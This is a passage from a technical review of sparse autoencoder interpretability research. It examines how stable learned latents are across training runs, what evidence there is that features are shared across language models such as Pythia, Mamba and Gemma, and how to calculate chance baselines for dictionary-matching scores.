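| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
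| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. BatchTopK, which the table omits, was almost identical to TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, since the ReLU SAEs are the most stable and explain the least variance, but SAEs with similar reconstruction can differ widely in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same variance, but the TopK SAE has about nine times the share of unstable latents. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third of the share of unstable latents.

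The plane example suggests one reason for ReLU's advantage. To represent a point at 0 degrees, run A needs one latent at strength 1, while run B needs two latents at strength 1 each. The L1 penalty is therefore twice as high for run B, so the penalty pushes directions towards places where the data are dense. TopK doesn't penalize strength, so it pushes directions there less as long as there are slots to spare. This would also explain why a higher *k* makes TopK less stable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that initialization and regularization (extra penalties or constraints in training) should determine whether runs agree on directions within a recurring subspace, and should matter less for agreement on the subspace itself. The ReLU results fit the first half of this prediction, but the second half is untested here because Gerasimov and colleagues report the subspace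 fit only for their main TopK recipe.

### Dictionaries built from recurring latents

If unstable latents are interchangeable, a dictionary should work about as well without them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least recurrent latents did worse than one that started from random weights, given the same training.

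The pooled SAE was slightly better than the standard one at detecting known concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and had better explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests of whether its latents isolate particular concepts. Its overall quality is therefore little different, but producing it requires training several SAEs. Reweighting the training loss so that errors in low-variance directions counted more also reduced instability, but it made reconstruction much worse.

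The pooled dictionary did not stay fully stable during the brief training, because some of its latents moved towards directions that were less likely to reappear. The loss does not reward instability, so these directions presumably helped with reconstruction. Unstable latents may be individually replaceable, but a dictionary seems to need some directions of this kind to fit the activations.

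## The view that features recur across models and sizes

The comparisons so far matched dictionaries trained on a single model. A stronger claim, usually called universality, is that separately trained models contain the same features, even if they differ in size or design. If so, features would seem to come from the language and the training task rather than the accidents of one run, and findings about one model would help researchers understand another. Universality is harder to test than consistency between seeds because the two dictionaries describe activations from different models.

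### Why decoder cosines no longer work

The residual stream has no natural axes. Rotating all of a trained model's residual stream activations, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to the stream to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. There is therefore no strong reason to expect two training runs to put a feature in the same direction, and the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is meaningless without first aligning the two spaces.

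Besides checking whether two latents fire on the same text, one can compare the distances between directions within each model, which can match even if one model's space is rotated relative to the other's. One can also fit a rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's, then compare them.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran the same text through two one-layer transformers and looked for pairs of latents, one from each model, whose activations were correlated. They based their claim that features exist beyond individual models on the matches they found. But these models were tiny, and the test matched latents one at a time, so it couldn't show whether the latents were also arranged in the same way.

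### Matching latents between Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia 160M with a version of Mamba of similar size. Mamba is a type of language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models have 768 dimensions and use the same tokenizer and training corpus. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both and recorded each Pythia latent's highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent:

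$$\rho_i = \max_j\, r(u_i, v_j).$$

The average was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia latents had a partner with a correlation above 0.95.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the search on a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia, which gave 0.81, and on a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, which gave 0.76. Retraining only the SAEs therefore puts the score 0.19 below a perfect 1. Retraining the model as well lowers it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.02. On this measure, most of the disagreement between Pythia and Mamba comes from the SAEs rather than the models. The 0.02 drop may be slightly too small, because Mamba's extra layers give it about 590,000 candidate latents, twice as many as the second Pythia.

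The lower reference point is less useful because it doesn't show how well unrelated SAE latents would match. Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's neurons with the corresponding units in Mamba and found almost no similarity, which shows only that SAE latents match better than neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found that 1 to 5% of neurons recur between transformers with different seeds.

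A rough calculation suggests that luck isn't the main concern. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of the million tokens and every candidate fires on 100 tokens at random. The best of 590,000 candidates would typically share only two tokens with the latent, for a correlation of about 0.02. The location of the matches is also evidence against luck. The best partner for a latent in one of Pythia's 12 layers was usually at about the same relative depth in Mamba. For example, a latent from layer 6 usually had its best partner near layer 12.

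More seriously, many of the best matches are trivial. Pairs with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Two models with the same tokenizer must both represent the current token, so such latents would probably recur even if the models had little else in common. Latents for more complex patterns usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those with the lowest scores were mostly uninterpretable.

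Two latents with a moderate score may still represent the same thing, since they may respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. This is good evidence that changing the architecture matters little, at least for two models trained on the same text.

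### Comparing the shape of two dictionaries

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues compare how latents are arranged in different models. They ask, for example, whether latents for "king" and "queen" that are close together in one model have counterparts that are close together in another. The individual directions may differ completely as long as the relations between them are similar.

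They first pair each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlate with it most strongly. Then they discard pairs whose strongest examples include punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and cases where several latents have the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remain.

The decoder directions of the remaining *n* pairs form two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with row *i* of each coming from the same pair. The matrices can have different numbers of columns, so the models don't need the same width. Two scores compare the matrices, and rotating either space changes neither score.

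The first is SVCCA, short for singular value canonical correlation analysis. It reduces each matrix to its main axes, *U*<sub>*X*</sub> and *U*<sub>*Y*</sub>, and looks for a weighted mix of the axes on each side such that the two mixes correlate as strongly as possible across the *n* pairs. It can then look for further mixes that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average over the *k* correlations it finds:

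$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\mathrm{corr}(U_X a_m,\; U_Y b_m).$$

The second is representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every two latents within a model,

$$D_{ij}(X) = \|x_i - x_j\|_2,$$

does the same for *Y*, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A score of 1 means that the distances have the same order in both models.

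Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings of the latents. Scores between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version were only somewhat higher, at 0.84 for SVCCA and 0.25 for RSA. Middle layers were usually the most similar, both between the two Gemma 2 models and between Pythia 70M and 160M.

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of latents whose top tokens belong to a category, such as emotions or countries. One baseline shuffles the pairs within the group. The other draws random groups of the same size from each dictionary, to see whether any two sets of latents would do as well. Every category beat the random groups. These are the results against shuffled pairs for layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, with a column added for the score that unrelated data would give if SVCCA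 used one axis per model:

| Category | Pairs | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, shuffled | Expected by chance, one axis | RSA, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

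All six categories score well above the shuffled baseline. In a similar comparison of Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, the countries category, which had only 21 pairs, narrowly failed the test (0.39 against 0.17, *p* = 0.07).

The added column suggests that SVCCA is comparing only about one axis from each space here, fewer than its definition implies. The absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* numbers averages about 0.8/√*n*, which almost exactly matches the shuffled scores. If SVCCA kept *k* axes from each of two unrelated spaces, the average squared correlation would be about *k*/*n*, so with ten axes and 24 pairs the typical chance correlation would be around 0.65 instead of 0.15.

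The scores therefore seem to depend on a single main axis in each model. If so, 0.70 means that latents at one end of the axis in one model tend to be at the corresponding end in the other. That is real agreement, but far less than a match between whole spaces. Dependence on a single axis would also explain why RSA, which uses all the distances, is so much lower, and why SVCCA can jump when the set of pairs changes. For layer 2 of Pythia 70M and layer 3 of Pythia 160M, removing cases where several latents had the same partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

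### Is a random pairing too easy to beat?

Lan and colleagues choose the best of thousands of partners for each latent, then discard most of the pairs. Some of their filters remove pairs that had lowered the scores. A random pairing does not benefit from this selection, so one might suspect that the selection produces the result.

The best reply is that activations determine the pairs, while the scores depend only on decoder directions. With max cosine, the same numbers select the partner and provide the score. If the partners here had matched only by chance in the 30,000 tokens used for Pythia, their decoder directions would be unlikely to form similar patterns, and the score should stay close to that of a random pairing. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.70 against 0.009.

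But a pairing can contain useful information without matching the same features. Latents with correlated activations tend to fire at similar rates. Suppose that in both models latents that fire often lie towards one end of the main axis and latents that fire rarely lie towards the other. Pairing latents with similar firing rates would then produce a high SVCCA even if no pair represented the same thing. A random pairing removes this pattern too, so scoring higher than a random pairing doesn't rule out this explanation.

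Shuffling partners within a category is a stricter test, because the latents still share a broad subject. The scores still fall to the chance level, so the shared subject alone can't explain the original scores, though firing rate could. Swapping partners only among latents that fire about equally often would test this. Lan and colleagues suggest another baseline for future work, which would compare a category with the same number of correlated latents from the whole dictionary.

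As another control, they trained one SAE on Pythia 70M and another on a copy in which they had randomized everything except the embedding layer. The two SAEs had very low similarity, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This figure should be compared with the 2 to 4% that survived for other SAEs from the same short training recipe, rather than with the usual 20%. The control also compares a random model with a trained one, but measuring how much agreement comes from the text alone would require comparing two random models.

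The quality of the SAEs also limits the scores. When two SAEs were trained on the same Pythia 70M with the short recipe and different seeds, their SVCCA scores for matching layers averaged only 0.376, about half the score for the two Gemma models. A low score between models may therefore be due more to the SAEs than to differences between the models.

Statistical significance doesn't measure how much the models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a permutation test on SAE features from different models and strongly rejects the hypothesis that they are independent. But two models that process the same inputs could hardly be independent. The size of the agreement and the share of latents it covers matter more. In the results above, that share is usually about a fifth, which is why Lan and colleagues claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar.

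### Two sizes of Gemma

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, apply much the same method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For their main results they match latents one to one, repeatedly taking the most correlated pair among those that remain. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, for layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, and RSA peaked at 0.22. Random pairings averaged between 0.005 and 0.034 on SVCCA. Letting several latents share a partner lowered the SVCCA peak only to 0.69.

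These numbers agree closely with the earlier ones for the same two models. Since the method is also nearly the same, the agreement mainly shows that the result is repeatable. The doubts about the baseline and the number of axes remain.

In the study, which layers looked most alike depended on the measure. SVCCA and RSA scores were higher in middle layers, but the average correlation between paired activations was highest in some early and late layers. Latents can evidently fire on the same tokens in both models without being arranged in the same way.

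Son and colleagues also combined categories. Latents for emotions and time together scored 0.62, against 0.13 for shuffled pairs, and those for nature and people scored 0.63, against 0.17. Countries and people scored 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13, though a reader could easily mistake the reported *p*-value of 0.02 for evidence of similarity. The researchers suggest that models are unlikely to group these two subjects together, but this is hard to judge because their combination came from a different pair of layers than the other two.

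### Agreement up to a rotation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, aligns the activation spaces directly. The main experiment uses nine Pythia 70M models, each with 512 dimensions, trained from different seeds. McCann runs the same text through two of them and collects their activations in matrices *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>*N*</sub>, with one row per token. The Procrustes method then finds the rotation that brings the two closest together:

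$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I}\ \|A_N O - A_0\|_F.$$

Without this rotation, an SAE trained on one model reconstructs another model's activations poorly, and from the middle layers onward it does worse than predicting the average activation. With the rotation, explained variance returns to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to a rotation.

However, good reconstruction after rotation is weak evidence for shared features. On a small transformer trained to match brackets, McCann also gave the SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in this noise, which contains no features, and 0.976 to 0.990 of the variance in another model's activations after rotation. A rotation that only lined up the main axes of the two sets of activations could therefore restore most of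 the reconstruction.

*Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's own summary of the work, proposes a test for larger models that has the same problem. Under this test, the account is refuted if rotation fails to improve reconstruction for a pair of models with more than ten billion parameters. But rotation would probably improve reconstruction even if the models shared only the overall shape of their activations.

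Firing patterns are more convincing evidence. McCann applied one SAE to two Pythia models and correlated each latent's activations on the same tokens. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Noise couldn't produce this, because it has no connection to particular tokens. But the match is only partial, since just over half of the latents had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation at the best layer, and only 15% did at the worst.

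McCann also argues that *R* looks like a completely random rotation. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector unchanged:

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

The trace tr(*R*), the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation in many dimensions. The expected distance is therefore about √(2 × 512) = 32, and the average measured distance was 31.99. The eigenvalues of *R* also have the expected distribution. Neither result proves that *R* is random, because a non-random matrix that moves every coordinate one place along also has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann shows that *R* isn't close to any reordering of the coordinates, but this doesn't rule out a similar shift along other axes.

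The most puzzling result is that decoder directions match without any rotation. For SAEs trained on different Pythia 70M models, the mean max cosine is 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If the models' spaces differ by a random rotation, their directions for the same feature should be almost perpendicular. The best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16, so shared features can't explain scores above 0.9.

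McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated spaces. But a decoder has to rebuild activations in the same space its encoder reads from. If one model's features are rotated relative to the other's, its decoder directions should be rotated too.

The cause may be how McCann trained the SAEs. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. If all the SAEs had the same starting weights and moved little during training, their decoders would remain similar whatever the models had learned. McCann doesn't state how the SAEs were initialized, so this is only a guess. One could test it by giving each SAE a different seed, or by applying *R* to one decoder before matching. Applying *R* should raise the cosines if they reflect shared features and lower them if they are left over from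 a common start.

Lan and colleagues pair latents by activation and score them with measures unaffected by rotation. McCann's criticism therefore does not apply to their work, which McCann includes as an example when presenting high decoder cosines as the usual evidence for universality.

### One dictionary for several models

Another way to make latents comparable is to train a single SAE on several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does this for four language models, after mapping their activations into a common space. The SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time, and receives no information about which model an activation came from. On matched inputs, any two of the models share about 24 of the 32 active latents. Two sets of 32 latents chosen at random would usually have none in common.

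A fifth model, OLMo, did equally well even though the SAE had never seen its activations. This shows that a shared vocabulary can extend to a new model. It doesn't show that separate SAEs would find the same latents, because every model used the same dictionary from the start.

### Recurrence across dictionary sizes

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a reason the same features might keep appearing. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most *K* items from a fixed list of *M* "atoms". If the data contain enough different combinations, any dictionary with fewer than *M* items that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2*K* items for some activations.

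The paper illustrates this with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the combination would be convenient, but describing a tree elsewhere would then require a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. A good sparse dictionary should therefore contain the atoms rather than their combinations. A dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should capture the most common ones first, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones.

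The experiments used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Some latents for broad categories disappeared at a medium width and returned at a larger one. This complicates the account by Leask and colleagues, in which wider dictionaries replace general latents with more specific ones.

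It can be true even if larger dictionaries agree less, as Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, and their matches make up about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. A core of common features could recur at every size while most of the largest dictionary changed from run to run.

SAEs trained on different kinds of text also shared features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% of principal components, which are the main axes of variation in the data. This suggests that the overlap is more than a similarity in the data's overall shape, but the comparison doesn't measure how often a search through thousands of unrelated latents would find a match by chance. The predictions also concern dictionaries for a single model, and two models could each have a stable but different set of atoms.

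## How much agreement random directions produce

When two dictionaries describe the same activation space, the random-dictionary null is the score that two sets of uniformly random directions would get under the same matching rule. It depends only on the number of dimensions *d*, the number of latents *n* and the matching rule, so one can calculate it without training anything.

### The cosine between two random directions

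Hold one direction fixed and treat it as north on a sphere of radius 1. The cosine *t* between it and a second direction is then the second direction's height above the equator. All the directions at height *t* form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − *t*²), so there is less room near the poles than near the equator, and the difference grows with the number of dimensions. Measuring the size of each thin band gives the probability density of the cosine:

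$$f(t) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 < t < 1.$$

The fraction in front only makes the total probability equal 1. Its Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine is equally likely. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small or Pythia 160M, the exponent is 382.5, and the density at a cosine of 0.1 is about 2% of its peak.

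Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, use this density to make precise the folklore that random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√*d*, which is about 0.35 in 8 dimensions, 0.09 in 128 and 0.04 in 768. As *d* grows, the distribution approaches a normal curve.

### The best of many candidates

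A matching rule doesn't pick a partner at random, though. It searches the other dictionary for the best one. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a single random cosine is at most *t*. The best of *n* independent candidates is at most *t* only if all of them are, which has probability *F*(*t*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The expected best match is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le n} t_j\Big] \approx \int_0^1 \big(1 - F(t)^n\big)\,dt.$$

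(The exact formula also subtracts a term for the case where every candidate has a negative cosine, but that term is negligible with more than a few candidates.) Averaging over latents doesn't change the expected value, so it is also the chance level for MMCS.

Take *d* = 768 and *n* = 16,384, a common dictionary size for models of this width:

| Cosine *t* | Expected number of candidates above *t* | Probability that none is above *t* |
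|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 7.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last column, *F*(*t*)<sup>*n*</sup>, climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow range, so nearly every latent has a best match between about 0.12 and 0.17. The area under *F*(*t*)<sup>*n*</sup> from 0 to 1 is 0.857, so the expected best match is 1 − 0.857 ≈ 0.14.

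There is a quicker estimate. In many dimensions the density falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*dt*²/2</sup>. Setting *n* times this quantity equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

Here ln *n* is 9.70, so the estimate is √(19.41/768) ≈ 0.16. This is somewhat too high because it overstates how many candidates lie far in the tail. Only about 7% of latents would have a partner that close.

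The formula also shows that the chance level depends more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary to 32,768 latents raises the chance level only from 0.143 to 0.149, while halving the number of dimensions raises it by about 40%. A chance level calculated for one model therefore doesn't apply to a model of a different width, even if the dictionaries are the same size.

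| Dimensions | Latents | Rule | Rough estimate | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | Best absolute cosine | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 2,048 | Best cosine | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 768 | 16,384 | Best cosine | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | Best cosine | 0.08 | 0.07 |

For 128 dimensions, the rough estimate is √(2 × 7.62/128) ≈ 0.35, and the integral gives 0.30. The last row has the dimensions of Llama 3 8B and the dictionary size that Paulo and Belrose used for it.

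Scores such as PW-MCC take absolute values, so each latent can match a candidate with either sign. In high dimensions, this has almost the same effect as doubling *n*, which barely changes the random baseline.

One-to-one matching lowers the chance level, because some latents can't be paired with their closest match. The formula above doesn't cover this case, but it is easy to simulate. *PhysSAE*, the study of networks that solve physics equations, used the Hungarian method to match two random Gaussian dictionaries of 512 directions in 128 dimensions and got an average cosine of 0.255. The best-cosine formula gives about 0.266 for the same sizes, so the one-to-one rule lowers the average by only about 0.01 here.

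### The lower of two peaks

These numbers explain the lower of the two peaks in early max-cosine data, near 0.3. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a 2023 blog post, reported both peaks in SAEs trained on a tiny six-layer language model. The activations came from a feed-forward layer with 128 dimensions, and the dictionaries ranged from a few hundred latents to several thousand. When the researchers matched each latent in a smaller dictionary with its closest counterpart in a larger one, the lower peak fell between about 0.25 and 0.4.

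In 128 dimensions, a direction's best match among 2,048 random candidates has an average cosine similarity of 0.30, and 95% of best matches fall between about 0.25 and 0.36. Searching 4,096 candidates raises the average only to 0.31.

The number of close matches rose with dictionary size, but the number of latents at chance level rose faster, which lowered the average similarity (MMCS). At a dictionary size of 2,048, most latents had no counterpart in the dictionary of 4,096. Without this calculation, these results could easily be misread as evidence that larger SAEs were losing the features that smaller ones had found.

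We can't tell from a chance-level cosine why a latent has no counterpart. Many of the unmatched latents were never active, but others could have represented something real that the larger dictionary missed.

Paulo and Belrose's similar-looking lower hump probably reflects more than chance. On their SAEs with 32,768 latents, the pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed had an average cosine of 0.33. The chance level for a dictionary of this size is 0.15 in Pythia 160M's 768 dimensions, though 0.33 would be chance in 128 dimensions. Even the highest of the roughly one billion cosines between two random dictionaries would be only about 0.22 in 768 dimensions. So these latents are poor matches for each other, but their directions are closer than chance would explain. The cause could be a partly shared feature, or only the uneven shape of the activations, which affects both dictionaries.

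By the same comparison, the loosest cutoff that Ghosh and colleagues tried, 0.3, is already higher than random directions reach in Pythia's 768 dimensions. Lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.3 therefore admits weaker matches but hardly any that arise by chance.

### A score of 0.63 in eight dimensions

Chance matters far more in the artificial test by Song and colleagues, in which a TopK SAE scored 0.97 at recovering 16 known directions in eight dimensions and a standard SAE scored 0.63. The score of 0.63 makes it look as if the standard SAE had found roughly two thirds of the directions.

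With *d* = 8, the density of the cosine between two random directions is proportional to (1 − *t*²)<sup>5/2</sup>, which is broad. The absolute cosine is at most 0.7 with probability 0.964. All 16 candidates fall below 0.7 with probability 0.964<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.56, so about 44% of random directions have a partner above the usual cutoff for a match. Integrating over all values of *t* gives an expected best match of 0.68, which is higher than the standard SAE's score.

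The test used one-to-one matching, so the chance level is somewhat lower than 0.68. When a direction's closest match is already taken, the next best one available tends to be a worse substitute among 16 candidates than among 512. The chance level is roughly estimated at 0.60 to 0.65. The standard SAE's 0.63 is therefore no evidence that it recovered any of the true directions, since 16 random directions would have done about as well.

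The case for TopK still holds, because its score of 0.97 is far above chance. The difference between the two SAEs may even be larger than the gap between their scores, since the TopK SAE found nearly all of the right directions and the standard SAE may have found none. The standard SAE's earlier peak of 0.72 does look better than chance, so it may have started to find the right directions and then lost them. PW-MCC ended close to the recovery score for both types of SAE, so the standard SAE's agreement between seeds was probably near chance as well.

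The language-model scores in the same paper don't have this problem. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the chance level for 16,384 latents with absolute cosines is about 0.15, and even the lowest-ranked SAE type scored 0.47. The chance level also accounts for why matched pairs with cosines below about 0.11 had explanations with almost nothing in common, since matched pairs of unrelated latents in a model of this size would typically have cosines at least that high.

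### Agreement comes later than good reconstruction

Liu derives the random-dictionary null in the same way, from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. The predictions came within 0.03% of simulated values in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Such precision is possible because the null hardly varies. A single latent's best-match cosine depends on chance, but the average over 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions would change by only about 0.0001 between random draws.

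Liu used this baseline to show that agreement on the small arithmetic model was still at chance when reconstruction settled, and only later reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. The random level was therefore 0.30 (0.73 / 2.44), as the formula predicts for about 2,000 latents in this model's 128 dimensions.

Liu found higher ratios on language models. On one layer of Pythia 410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, agreement was 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level for dictionaries 1.3 to 10 times as large as the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill). Before the SAEs had trained for long enough, agreement seemed to depend on staying below some critical size, but this threshold disappeared with more training. Comparing dictionary widths at a fixed training budget can therefore mislead, because the larger dictionary may be less fully trained.

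The ratios are harder to compare than they look. A perfect score would be only 3.3 times chance in the arithmetic model, so 4.7 is impossible there. In 1,024 dimensions, the chance level for a dictionary of 1,000 to 10,000 latents is 0.10 to 0.12. If Liu's dictionaries were in that range, a ratio of 4.3 to 4.7 would mean a score of about 0.44 to 0.57, lower than the 0.73 of the small model. One way around this is to measure how far a score *s* has moved from the chance level *s*<sub>0</sub> towards perfect agreement:

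$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

The arithmetic model gets (0.73 − 0.30)/0.70 ≈ 0.61 and Pythia 410M would get between 0.37 and 0.51, which reverses the order of the two models.

Liu also reports a case in which a score far above chance meant very little. When the training recipe reset dead latents, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without resets. Liu calls this a "phantom consistency artifact". It likely happens because resets point dead latents at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs on the same data will reconstruct many of the same inputs badly, so they reset their latents to similar directions. The agreement at that point comes from the reset rule and the shared data, and it fades as training moves the latents. Measuring agreement only at epoch 10 would make this recipe look the most consistent.

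*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, whose abstract also appears under the title *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, responds to the same concern with a proposal for benchmarks. It recommends a separate random null for each score, since a best-cosine average, a one-to-one average and a firing overlap have different chance levels. It also treats the scores for different pairs of seeds as dependent, because pairs can share a run. With five runs, for example, one odd run can affect four of the ten pairwise scores.

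The reported gap of at most 1.5% between decoder similarity and the null would be a difference of about 0.002 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions. That is around 20 times the random variation in the average, so a significance test would probably reject chance even though the dictionaries would have practically nothing in common. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but the measures based on activations and function lagged behind.

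### A low bar for language models

In a language model, the random-dictionary null is so low that almost any pair of trained dictionaries exceeds it. In 768 dimensions, the probability that two random directions reach the usual cutoff of 0.7 is about 10<sup>−114</sup>. Even with the roughly 270 million pairs between two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the expected share of matches under this null is effectively zero.

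The null therefore can't settle the dispute described earlier over how much of a dictionary recurs and why. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% shared latents, Song and colleagues' average of 0.82, and the 52% of latents that Gerasimov and colleagues call stable are all far above the null, so comparing them with it shows only that some of the dictionary recurs. The comparison is much more useful when the dimension is small, when training has been short, or when the result is an average that includes many poor matches.

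Psychologists ran into the same limit decades ago. Factor analysis explains people's answers to many test questions by a few underlying factors, each described by a list of loadings that say how strongly it affects each question. To see whether two studies had found the same factor, researchers computed the congruence coefficient,

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2\,\sum_j b_j^2}},$$

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> are the two factors' loadings on question *j*. This is the cosine between the two lists. Since they matched factors before comparing them, they also needed to know how high the coefficient would be by chance.

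Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, matched random factor patterns by computer and published tables of the results. They suspected that a formula might exist but didn't find one. Broadbooks and Elmore (1983), in *An Investigation of the Sampling Distribution of the Congruence Coefficient*, report Korth's 1978 caution that the tables are for testing whether two matched sets of vectors are random, and that rejecting this hypothesis does not establish that two factors are identical.

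Broadbooks and Elmore simulated pairs of factors with known degrees of similarity, from 0 to 0.99. For unrelated factors, the coefficient behaved much like an ordinary correlation, with the same spread or less, so the usual significance test would be safe. For related factors, it did not behave like a correlation, and the estimates were often biased. Estimating how similar two factors are is therefore harder than testing whether they are related, and a null for unrelated factors does not help with the estimate. Their simulation extracted only one factor from each data set, so it left out the search for a matching partner, which raises chance scores in SAE comparisons.

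### When directions crowd together

The formula also assumes that directions are spread evenly. If the uneven shape of the activations biases both dictionaries towards the same axes, their chance agreement will be higher, as it would be in a space with fewer dimensions.

Suppose the directions in both dictionaries are random but favour certain axes, with a share λ<sub>*i*</sub> of their squared length falling on axis *i* on average. The mean squared cosine between two of them is then roughly Σλ<sub>*i*</sub>² instead of 1/*d*, so the number of dimensions that matters for chance is about

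$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective number of dimensions is 768 if all 768 axes have equal shares of the squared length. If half the squared length falls on just 20 axes and the other 748 share the rest equally, it drops to about 78. The chance level for 16,384 latents then rises from 0.14 to roughly 0.4, which is above the average that Paulo and Belrose found for their poorly matched pairs. If every direction lay within 25 dimensions, the average best match would be about 0.70, and the usual cutoff would no longer exclude chance matches.

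It is unclear how much this happens in language-model SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in GPT-2. Spreading 16,384 directions evenly over 450 dimensions would raise the chance level only to about 0.19. But effective rank is a different average from *d*<sub>eff</sub> and can be much larger when a few axes dominate, so the true chance level may be higher.

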